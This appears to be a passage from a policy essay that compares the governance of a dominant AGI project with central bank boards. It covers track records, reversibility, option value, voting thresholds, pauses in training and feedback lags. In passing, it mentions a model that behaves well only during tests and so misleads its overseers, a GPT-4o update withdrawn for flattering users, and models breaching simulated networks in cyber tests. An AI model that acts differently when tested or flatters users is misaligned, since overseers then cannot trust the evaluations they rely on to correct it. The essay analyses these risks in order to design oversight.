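The 0.1 is the gap between the two success rates, 0.5 and 0.49 measure how much luck affects a single decision in each case, and 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the two risks of error. At eight meetings a year, 150 decisions take about 19 years. A Fed governor who serves a full fourteen-year term attends about 112 meetings, which is fewer than the 150 needed. Even 150 is optimistic, because it assumes that each decision is independent of the one before and that everyone can agree afterwards which decisions were right.

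Testing for rare failures takes even more trials. A system that fails in 1 per cent of its uses has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 uses without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So it takes about 300 trials without a failure to say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, which seems high if the failure is a catastrophe, it takes about 30,000. A board that approved one new model every three months would need 75 years to make 300 approvals.

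No AGI board will have a record like this for its main decisions, so nobody should expect to reappoint or dismiss its members based on one. One substitute is repeated testing. Developers can put a single model through the same test hundreds of times, which a central bank cannot do with an economy. The results are evidence of how that model behaves under the test conditions, but they are evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

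A board could also build a record by making many small predictions. Before each round of testing, its members could write down how likely they think the model is to pass each test, and someone outside the project could score the predictions. They could make 150 predictions in a few months. A member who predicts test results well might still be a poor judge of catastrophic risk, but the people who appoint the board would have good reason to replace anyone whose predictions are bad.

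### How central banks learned from failure

Central banks do their job better than they did a century ago, largely because they learned from their failures. Between 1929 and 1933 the American money stock fell by about a third, thousands of banks failed, and unemployment reached roughly a quarter of the workforce. Friedman and Schwartz (1963), in *A Monetary History of the United States*, put much of the blame on the Fed for not supplying banks with cash when it could have. They traced part of its inaction to the division of authority among the twelve regional Reserve Banks, several of which resisted the government bond purchases that the New York Fed wanted.

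In 1935, Congress addressed this by moving decisions about bond purchases to a committee on which the governors in Washington hold the majority, and by requiring the regional banks to carry those decisions out. It also removed the Treasury secretary from the Board. Much of what people now copy as the Fed model was therefore introduced to fix an earlier version of the Fed that had failed.

The repaired Fed failed again in the opposite direction, as consumer price inflation climbed through the 1970s and reached almost 15 per cent in early 1980. Under Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979, the Fed let short-term interest rates rise to nearly 20 per cent. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, and inflation fell below 4 per cent the following year. *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021) finds that the course of inflation from 1969 to 2005 fits a model in which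 policy regimes change and the public revises its opinion of the Fed over time. If that model is right, Volcker had to win back a reputation that earlier officials had lost.

Both failures did enormous harm, but the country survived and its institutions could learn from them. The Fed is a reassuring example mainly because even its worst mistakes were small enough for this to be possible. An AGI project might also get the chance to learn from a moderate accident, such as a model damaging a company's systems, but not from one that removed people's ability to correct the project.

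Central banks also learned from one another. New Zealand adopted an explicit inflation target in 1990, Canada and Britain soon followed, and dozens of countries have since copied the idea. A dominant AGI project by definition has no equals, so it would have no other project to copy, and nobody could compare it with a better-run one.

### The evidence that independence lowers inflation

Economists also tested the effects of central bank independence by comparing countries. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) ranked 16 rich countries by how independent their central banks were and compared their inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, the most independent, averaged about 3 per cent, while New Zealand and Spain, the least independent, averaged 7.6 and 8.5 per cent. The countries with independent central banks did not have slower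 growth or higher average unemployment.

A larger study, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), examined the laws of up to 72 countries and found more mixed results. Legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the better predictor was how often the central bank's governor lost the job. This agrees with Kohn's point that norms matter as well as statutes.

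It is harder to say whether independence causes the low inflation. As with Rogoff's evidence about timing, voters' dislike of inflation may explain both. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) suggested that banks and other financial firms are the common cause, because they lose from inflation and lobby for a central bank that will prevent it. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) found that independence explained little after accounting for factors such as openness to trade, government debt and political stability.

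Later work mostly supports the view that central bank independence lowers inflation, though the effect depends on a country's politics. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that an effect remained after correction for this bias. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2008) found that reforms lowered inflation most in countries with middling limits on their politicians. Politicians who faced few limits could undermine the reform, while countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy.

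Central bank independence probably lowers inflation under the right conditions, though economists still disagree about how much. They needed several decades of data from dozens of countries to reach even that conclusion. A single AGI board would provide only one observation, so its designers could not learn from experience whether its independence was working. They would have to rely on arguments about incentives and on evidence from other kinds of institution.

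### Releasing AI systems in steps

AI developers have their own version of learning by repetition, usually called iterative deployment. They aim to release gradually more capable systems and learn from each one before releasing the next. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the board of an AGI project would be in much the same position as a rate committee, making a new decision every few months after seeing the results of the previous one.

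Developers do learn from releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users found that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI's pre-release checks had missed the problem. A project that kept every model secret until the last one would probably not have discovered such faults.

The difficulty is that each release provides evidence about a system that the project is about to replace with a stronger one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example on 1 December 2026. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged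 22 steps.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest of these, a network with stronger security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers left no intentional way in, so a model had to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

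The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have been a very poor guide to what came next. Twelve failures in a row show only that a model's success rate is probably below about 22 per cent, and they are hardly any evidence about the next model.

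Tests of graded difficulty gave more warning, because a range that a model either solves or doesn't can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities, reports results on easy, medium and hard challenges. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. A board that had seen GPT-5.6 Sol solve about one hard challenge in six would have had reason to expect trouble from its successor, though it could not have predicted from these percentages that the successor would beat the range every time.

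OpenAI also tested its new model instead of relying on the earlier record. Its safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and said it had stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Iterative deployment is most defensible when developers test each new model afresh like this. It is much weaker as an argument that the next model will be safe because the previous ones were. It also cannot help a project decide whether to train the next model, because there is not yet a model to test.

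A dominant project could make iterative deployment work better than competing companies can. It wouldn't lose ground to a close rival by waiting, so it could make each model a smaller advance on the last and study each for longer. It could also gradually give the same model more access, for example by letting it read a company's code for some months before letting it change any. A model's track record is a much better guide to how it will behave with more access than to how a different model will behave. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed checkpoints before each new grant of access would suit this approach well.

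### Which AGI decisions come round again

All six of the decisions that a dominant project's board would face recur in some form.

| Decision | When it recurs | What earlier rounds leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | With each generation of models | Whether more computing power or a new method will produce unexpected abilities |
| Internal deployment | With each model and each grant of access | Whether a more capable model would misuse the same access |
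| Handing AI research to AI | In steps, as models take over more of the work | Whether staff will still be able to check the work after the next step |
| Military or intelligence use | With each new operation or programme | What happens if a government uses the system to seek lasting superiority |
| Public release | With each model and update | Whether the existing safeguards will hold for a stronger model |
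| Release of the weights | With each model | What outsiders will do with a more capable one |

The same kinds of AGI decision therefore recur, but the few decisions that matter most may happen only once. A government that uses its lead to disable every rival programme does so once, as does a project that settles a system's values and then lets that system design its successors without human checks. The partners in an international project can give up their own programmes only once if they have no realistic way to restart them.

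These exceptional decisions are likely to come up in the middle of an ordinary series. The training run that produces a dangerous new ability may look much like the previous five when the board approves it, so an AGI board that is used to approving runs could approve the one it should have refused. A rate committee risks little by treating a decision as routine, because it can correct a mistake at its next meeting a few weeks later.

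The Fed's long, staggered terms still let voters change the board's direction over a decade or so, as seats fall vacant. If the most important AGI decisions all fall within three or four years, the same terms would give voters almost no chance to correct an AGI board through appointments. The first members would make those decisions, so their selection deserves far more scrutiny than a Fed nomination, and probably support from more than one party.

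The central bank model, with a standing board that meets regularly and builds up a record, is reasonable for ordinary releases and small extensions of access. The hard part is deciding what counts as ordinary. Managers who want to move quickly have an incentive to describe the next step as routine, so the rule should not depend on their description. One workable rule would end routine treatment as soon as a model passes a dangerous-capability test that all of its predecessors failed. The board would then have to consider that model as though there were no record. GPT-6 Astra's first success on AISI's range would have triggered this rule.

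## Reversible and irreversible decisions

A rate committee can reverse a decision at its next meeting, but this does not undo the decision's effects in the meantime. The European Central Bank raised its main rate from 1 to 1.25 per cent in April 2011 and to 1.5 per cent in July because oil and food prices had pushed inflation above its target. Europe's government debt crisis then got worse, and the bank cut the rate in November and again in December, returning it to 1 per cent eight months after the first rise.

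By then the euro area had entered a recession that lasted until early 2013, and unemployment rose from about 10 to 12 per cent. Most of this damage came from the debt crisis and from the budget cuts that governments made in response. Nobody knows how much the two quarter-point rate rises added, but the later rate cuts could not undo the months people had already spent out of work.

Recessions can also do lasting harm. People who are unemployed for years lose skills and contacts, and firms cancel research they never resume. In *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy*, Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020) used more than a century of data from rich countries and found that unexpected interest rate rises reduced output for over a decade. Unexpected cuts had no comparable lasting effect, so a later cut may not restore the lost output.

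Interest rate decisions are harder to reverse than the comparison with AGI usually assumes. Central banks can tolerate this because they mostly change rates by a quarter of a point at a time, and the harm from a wrong step builds up over months, which gives them time to respond. An AGI project can also extend a model's access in small steps, but it can't publish a model's weights a little at a time.

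### What an AGI project could take back

Withdrawing a system works only if the project controls every copy and the users can manage without it. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could withdraw a flattering update in April 2025 by switching users back to the earlier version. This did not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already acted on.

Four months later OpenAI found the same model harder to withdraw. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. These users had lost little more than a familiar companion or writing aid. A hospital that had dismissed staff and given their work to the model would have a much stronger complaint. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools,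 which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

Publishing a model's weights is effectively irreversible. After Llama-1 leaked, Meta sent takedown requests, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them. Theft is equally hard to undo, so the reversibility of a project's other decisions depends partly on its security. For example, a board might approve a training run expecting to delete the model if tests go badly, but deletion achieves little if thieves have already copied the weights.

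| Decision | What the project can still do afterwards | What it may be unable to get back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Stop the run and delete the weights | Stolen copies, and knowledge of the method |
| Internal deployment | Cut off the model's access | Data that the model has leaked, and faults it has left in the code |
| Handing AI research to AI | Return the work to people | The skills and understanding that staff lost in the meantime |
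| Military or intelligence use | End the programme | Lives, and the trust of other countries |
| Public release | Switch users to an older model | Harm already done, and alternatives that users have given up |
| Release of the weights | Publish warnings and defences | Every copy |

A project can make most of these decisions more reversible by preparing for failure, for example by keeping the previous model ready to run and logging every change that a model makes to its code. It also needs something safe to go back to, which a dominant project might lack. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that developers tend to concentrate on a few designs, so the alternatives may be too far behind to use when harm appears. He proposes public funding for designs that the market neglects. A project with no close rivals would probably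 have to develop the alternatives itself.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The land can't be restored afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. Waiting keeps both choices open until more is known. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

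Suppose an AGI board thinks a new system is safe with 90 per cent probability. If it is safe, it is worth 100. If it is unsafe, it costs 20 when the project can withdraw it and 2,000 when the project cannot. Waiting a year would reveal which it is, but would cut the benefit of a safe system to 95. The board's choices then have these expected values:

- Approve now a system that the project can withdraw: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88
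- Approve now a system that the project cannot withdraw: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110
- Wait a year, and approve only if the system proves safe: 0.9 × 95 = 85.5

The board should approve the first system immediately and wait on the second, even though both are equally likely to be safe and would be equally useful if safe.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, applied the same reasoning to firms that build factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published in a journal in 1983) shows that a firm should commit only when the loss from delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a year's delay loses 5 if the system is safe, or 4.5 on average. The expected loss from a mistake is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the system that the project can withdraw, and 0.1 × 2,000 = 200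 for the one it cannot. The two sides are equal when an unsafe system causes a loss of 45.

Bernanke also showed that only possible bad news gives a reason to wait, because if the news is good, a firm that has already committed will be glad it did. Suppose a safe system were worth 1,000 instead of 100, and a year's delay still reduced that by only 5. Approving the irreversible system now would be worth 900 − 200 = 700, but waiting would be worth 0.9 × 995 = 895.5. A board that approved everything with a positive expected value would therefore approve irreversible systems too early. Managers who want an early release often point to how large the benefits are, but the case for releasing early depends on how much of the benefit a delay would lose.

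Waiting helps only if the board learns something. If the board had learned nothing after a year, the reversible system would by then be worth 0.9 × 95 − 2 = 83.5, less than the 88 it is worth today. The irreversible system would still be a bad bet, and the board would have to refuse it again.

Real tests catch some unsafe systems and miss others. If a year of testing caught half of all unsafe systems and never raised a false alarm, approving whatever passed would be worth 85.5 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −14.5, so the board would still have to refuse. The tests would have to catch more than about 57 per cent of unsafe systems for waiting to be worth anything. Boards should therefore assess how good the tests are before deciding how long to wait.

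### How quickly to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman extended this reasoning from a single decision to the whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows more productive every year. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If a disaster reveals it, some sectors that adopted the technology can't switch back, and the harm is greater the more productive the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, however many sectors have adopted it.

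Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of existing and, if it exists, takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the affected sectors would then be unable to stop using the technology. The estimated probability that the danger exists falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without it appearing, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 per cent.

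In the example, a better technology should spread more slowly because permanent harm grows along with the technology and the future is discounted at only 4 per cent a year. A harm that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500. These results are very sensitive to the discount rate, so 40 or 60 years is not a recommended timetable. The more robust result is that waiting becomes more valuable when harm is permanent and grows with the system's abilities, as it probably would with AGI.

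Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. One of their remedies is to allow the technology where it could do little damage and forbid it in the most dangerous sectors until the evidence is better. An AGI board could do this by approving a system for only some customers.

Gans reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about learning. In his model, society discovers harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe system does damage of 4 in each, and the second period counts for 90 per cent of the first. If nobody could learn anything, release would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. With learning, and if society can withdraw the system after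 the first period, full release is worthwhile whenever

1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ) > 0

where μ is the chance of harm. This holds up to about 39 per cent. The first period may bring an expected loss, but it also tells society whether to continue.

If society cannot withdraw the system, the prospect of learning from its use favours a narrower release for people who start out less worried about harm, and a wider release for some who start out more worried. In Gans's model, at a 20 per cent chance of harm, somebody who ignored learning would release the system everywhere, while somebody who accounted for it would release the system to about 69 per cent of the economy. At 28 per cent, somebody who ignored learning would not release it at all, while somebody who accounted for it would release the system to about 42 per cent.

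Environmental economists had argued about the same point decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed with their critics that the case for waiting weakens if only development can supply the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions could likewise be studied without development. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information, because the need to learn doesn't justify a large trial if a small one would reveal nearly everything.

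This second question weakens Gans's case for rapid adoption, because his model assumes that information grows in proportion to use. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery by releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people, but a trial with a small fraction of them would probably have revealed it too. Gans is more convincing when he points out that laboratory tests can detect a system's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm might look harmless in tests and still damage public debate once everybody uses it.

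Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, though they admit that early use might teach something or add to the danger. Both points apply to an AGI project, but to different harms. Without releasing a model, testers can measure whether it can break into a network, as AISI did with its cyber ranges. It is much harder to test how teachers, voters or investors will respond to a model, and a limited release that the project can reverse is a sensible way to find out, as long as society could recover from any harm it revealed.

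### How many votes an irreversible decision should need

The Fed's rate committee decides by simple majority, as most central bank committees do. Whether an AGI board should require more votes depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do compared with a wrong refusal.

Suppose the board has five members who judge independently, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. An unsafe system gets three or more votes with probability

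10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 per cent. The table gives the results for stricter rules, along with the expected value of each rule for the irreversible system in the earlier example.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of approving a safe system | Value if a refusal is final | Value if a refusal means waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 94% | 73.2 | 78.2 |
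| Four of five | 0.7% | 74% | 65.0 | 87.5 |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% | 29.4 | 86.9 |

When a refusal is final, a simple majority is the best of the three rules, even though an unsafe system would cause a loss of 2,000. Requiring four votes prevents most of the remaining disasters but rejects about a quarter of the safe systems. The loss from an unsafe system would have to exceed 3,600 for four votes to be better than three, and 57,600 for unanimity to be better than four.

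A supermajority becomes much more attractive if a refusal only postpones the decision until better evidence arrives. The loss from wrongly refusing a safe system then falls from 100 to 5. Four votes are best when the loss from approving an unsafe system is between 180 and 2,880, and unanimity is best above that. A simple majority is still best for the system that the project can withdraw, where that loss is only 20. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to require a supermajority at each checkpoint and a simple majority for low-risk, reversible matters, provided that refused systems come back to the board with new evidence.

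These figures hold only if the members make independent mistakes, which is unlikely. They would probably read the same test results, prepared by the same staff, and a model that behaved well only during tests would mislead all of them. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all five reach the same judgment for the same reasons, and that this shared judgment is also right 80 per cent of the time. If approval requires a unanimous vote, the members then approve an unsafe system 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.03 per cent. The rate is 5.5 per cent if approval requires four votes out of five, and 9.3 per cent if it requires a simple majority.

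Stricter voting rules can't bring the risk below that 5 per cent, and neither can adding members who rely on the same evidence. The project would gain more by giving some members their own budget for tests run by people outside the project.

The voting rule itself may also change how members vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous jury can make wrongful convictions more likely. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everybody else votes to convict, which is strong evidence of guilt. The same reasoning would apply to an AGI board. In the example, a member who doubts a system but assumes that the other four have approved it on their own judgment should put the chance that it is unsafe at only about 1 in 577. The expected loss is then about 3.5 from approval and about 5 from delay, so this member votes yes. If all five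 reason this way, their votes no longer show what each of them thinks of the system.

Economists have also tested committees in the laboratory. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, gave Princeton students two tasks, first alone and then in groups. In one, the students watched draws from an urn and had to notice when the mixture inside had changed. In the other, they set the interest rate in a simulated economy that had suffered a hidden shock. The groups made better decisions on average and, contrary to what many people expect, were no slower. According to the version published in 2005, this was true under both majority rule and unanimity.

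Other experiments suggest why groups do better. Lombardelli and colleagues (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, had economics students play a similar game in committees of five. Part of the improvement came from outvoting bad players, but a significant part seemed to come from players learning from one another's choices. In *Leadership in Groups*, a later experiment by Blinder and Morgan, groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

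These results are a good reason to give the decision to a committee instead of a chief executive. They offer much less support for supermajorities. The students played the same game many times, saw the outcomes and could correct a bad move in the next round, so the experiments are a better guide to setting interest rates than to publishing a model's weights.

The finding that unanimity made little difference is also a reason for caution, because people who talk until they agree are no longer casting the independent votes that the table is based on. Discussion improves the average decision but makes members more likely to be wrong together. An AGI board could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent votes if each member wrote down a judgment before the discussion, and the board required further tests whenever two or more of these first judgments were negative.

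### What delay costs

Refusal can also do irreversible harm, which the argument so far has left out. If an AGI system would have led to a cure for a disease, approving it after a year's delay does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A project that delays might also lose its lead to a less careful rival and never regain it.

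Option value already accounts for such costs, because Bernanke's rule compares the cost of delay with the expected cost of a mistake. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong. The disagreement is about the size of the two costs. If an unsafe system would cost 300 instead of 2,000, approving it now would be worth 60, and waiting would be better only if a year's delay reduced the value of a safe system by less than about 33. At 2,000, no cost of delay could justify immediate approval, because refusing altogether would be better.

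On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His statement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues its developers' intended aims. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

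Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

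The estimated delay of two to three days gives governments very little extra time to prepare. It matters less for Anthropic's stated purpose, which was to improve security before the weights exist. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so six weeks of security work beforehand may be valuable even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. The short delay also suggests that the pause had little downside, since it probably hardly delays useful capabilities either.

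Anthropic also adopted a second kind of delay as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that the law should require such a wait across the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait preserves option value in internal deployment, because the company can test the model before the model helps design its successor.

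Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. All these figures come from one family of models with wide ranges of uncertainty, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

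Amodei considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A dominant project could wait for a while before that became a danger, although its lead would shrink with every year it waited. But delay would still harm patients, and a board that faced no competition might find it too easy to overlook them.

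The loss from delay also accumulates. In the example, delaying a safe system by one year loses 5, which is small compared with the possible loss of 2,000 that the delay avoids. But a board that postponed the decision ten times would lose 50, and the later years would be wasted if it had already learned all it could from the tests. Each time the board refuses, it should therefore name the tests that could change its mind and set a date for the next vote. To refuse again, it would have to explain what it was likely to learn in another year. The system should stay off in the meantime, because if a refusal lapsed automatically, managers could get the system turned on by delaying the tests.

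## How soon and how clearly the results appear

Setting a date for the next vote helps an AGI board only if something will be clearer by then. Even central banks get little early evidence of what a rate decision has done. The inflation figures that statistics offices publish each month mostly reflect events from long before the latest decision, and the reaction of financial markets, which comes within minutes, is only a forecast.

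### How long a rate change takes to work

*Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havránek and Rusnák, 2012) collects 198 estimates of how long an unexpected rise in the policy rate takes to have its strongest effect on prices. The estimates come from statistical models in 67 published studies of 30 countries. The average was 33.5 months, or 29 after correcting for weaknesses in some of the studies. Large rich economies were slower, at about 40 months in Britain, 42 in the United States and 48 in the euro area.

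Even these figures are rough, because in 98 of the 198 estimates prices were still falling at the end of the period studied, and the last month was used in place of the true lag. In the other 100, prices reached their lowest point after 18 months on average. Most central banks with an inflation target plan 12 to 24 months ahead, which is closer to this 18-month average.

A larger review of 409 studies, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests* (Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, 2025), finds that the effect on prices is small and peaks later still, after four to five years. In a simple average of the studies, a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers prices by 0.75 per cent. But researchers are more likely to publish results that fit the standard theory, and correcting for this reduces the fall to about 0.15 per cent. An ordinary quarter-point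 change would then move prices by about 0.04 per cent, spread over several years. Statistics offices publish inflation to the nearest 0.1 point, so nobody could see the effect of one such decision in the figures.

Monetary policy as a whole may have larger effects than these studies find, because they measure surprises and so leave out most of what a predictable commitment to low inflation does to the wages and prices that people agree. Inflation is easy to measure, but nobody can judge a single rate decision by watching what inflation does next. In 29 months, a committee that meets eight times a year makes about 19 further decisions, and oil prices and taxes change too, so it is hard to work out how much of the inflation the committee caused.

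### Judging the bank before the results arrive

Overseers cope with the delay partly by judging forecasts. Every quarter the Bank of England publishes a forecast of the economy for the next three years. Members of Parliament can ask whether a rate decision made sense given the forecast, and later whether the forecast was accurate. The governor must also write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the 2 per cent target by more than one percentage point.

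Bond prices also indicate how much inflation investors expect. Some government bonds make payments that rise with inflation, and the gap between their yield and that of ordinary bonds is roughly the expected rate. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.3 per cent and an inflation-linked one yields 1.9 per cent, investors expect inflation of about 2.4 per cent a year. The measure is imperfect because part of the gap compensates investors for risk, but it is available every day. A lasting rise in the gap suggests that investors doubt the central bank will meet its inflation target, years before official statistics could confirm a miss.

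After the pandemic, UK inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecasts (Bank of England, *Forecast Evaluation Report*, 2026). In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to investigate the forecasting failure. For his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he drew on about 60 interviews and attended the meetings where staff and committee members prepared that November's forecast and rate decision. He also compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks and of outside forecasters.

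The others had made errors of similar size, so he concluded that global shocks explained most of the failure and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He was harsher about the Bank's tools, finding that some key software was out of date and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff also tended to build each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, which could hide a real change in the economy.

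Bernanke recommended that staff regularly explain their errors, and the 2026 report is one response. It attributes about half of the peak error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. It does not offer that explanation for the period after 2022, when the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages repeatedly proved too low. Bank staff were assessing their own institution, but they published their code, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. Many people outside the Bank are also able to challenge its forecasting. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise how academics, market economists and business analysts responded to Bernanke's review, including their complaints about its omissions.

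Bernanke could tell whether forecast errors came from bad luck or poor work because other central banks had faced the same shocks. A dominant AGI project has no peers, so its board would have to use a simpler benchmark, such as a straight line drawn through the results for earlier models. The board could compare that line with its staff's predictions of each new model's test scores and serious faults. If the predictions are no more accurate than the line, the board should stop relying on them.

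### How markets react to political pressure

Investors also react when politicians pressure a central bank. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, studied tweets in which President Trump criticised the Fed and pressed for lower interest rates. They used federal funds futures, contracts whose payoff depends on the average overnight interest rate in a given future month. The prices of these contracts reflect what traders expect the Fed to do. For each tweet, they compared the price of the last trade before it with that of the first trade at least five minutes after it. They dropped tweets that coincided with other relevant news.

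The average tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and by 0.64 for the most distant contracts. The Fed usually moves its rate by 25 basis points, so 0.26 is equivalent to a rise of about one percentage point in the probability of a cut. Contracts that expired before the next Fed meeting hardly moved, as we would expect if the tweets changed views of the Fed's future decisions.

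The effects were much larger over a full day, at 2.15 basis points per tweet. Together, the tweets lowered expected rates by 10 to 27 basis points in the five-minute windows and by 64 to 115 over full days. The smaller totals are more trustworthy, because other news can also move expected rates over a full day. Bianchi and colleagues also argue, from a separate statistical model, that the Fed's actual policy became looser after the tweets. If so, the pressure still did not stop the Fed from raising rates three times in the eight months after the first tweet.

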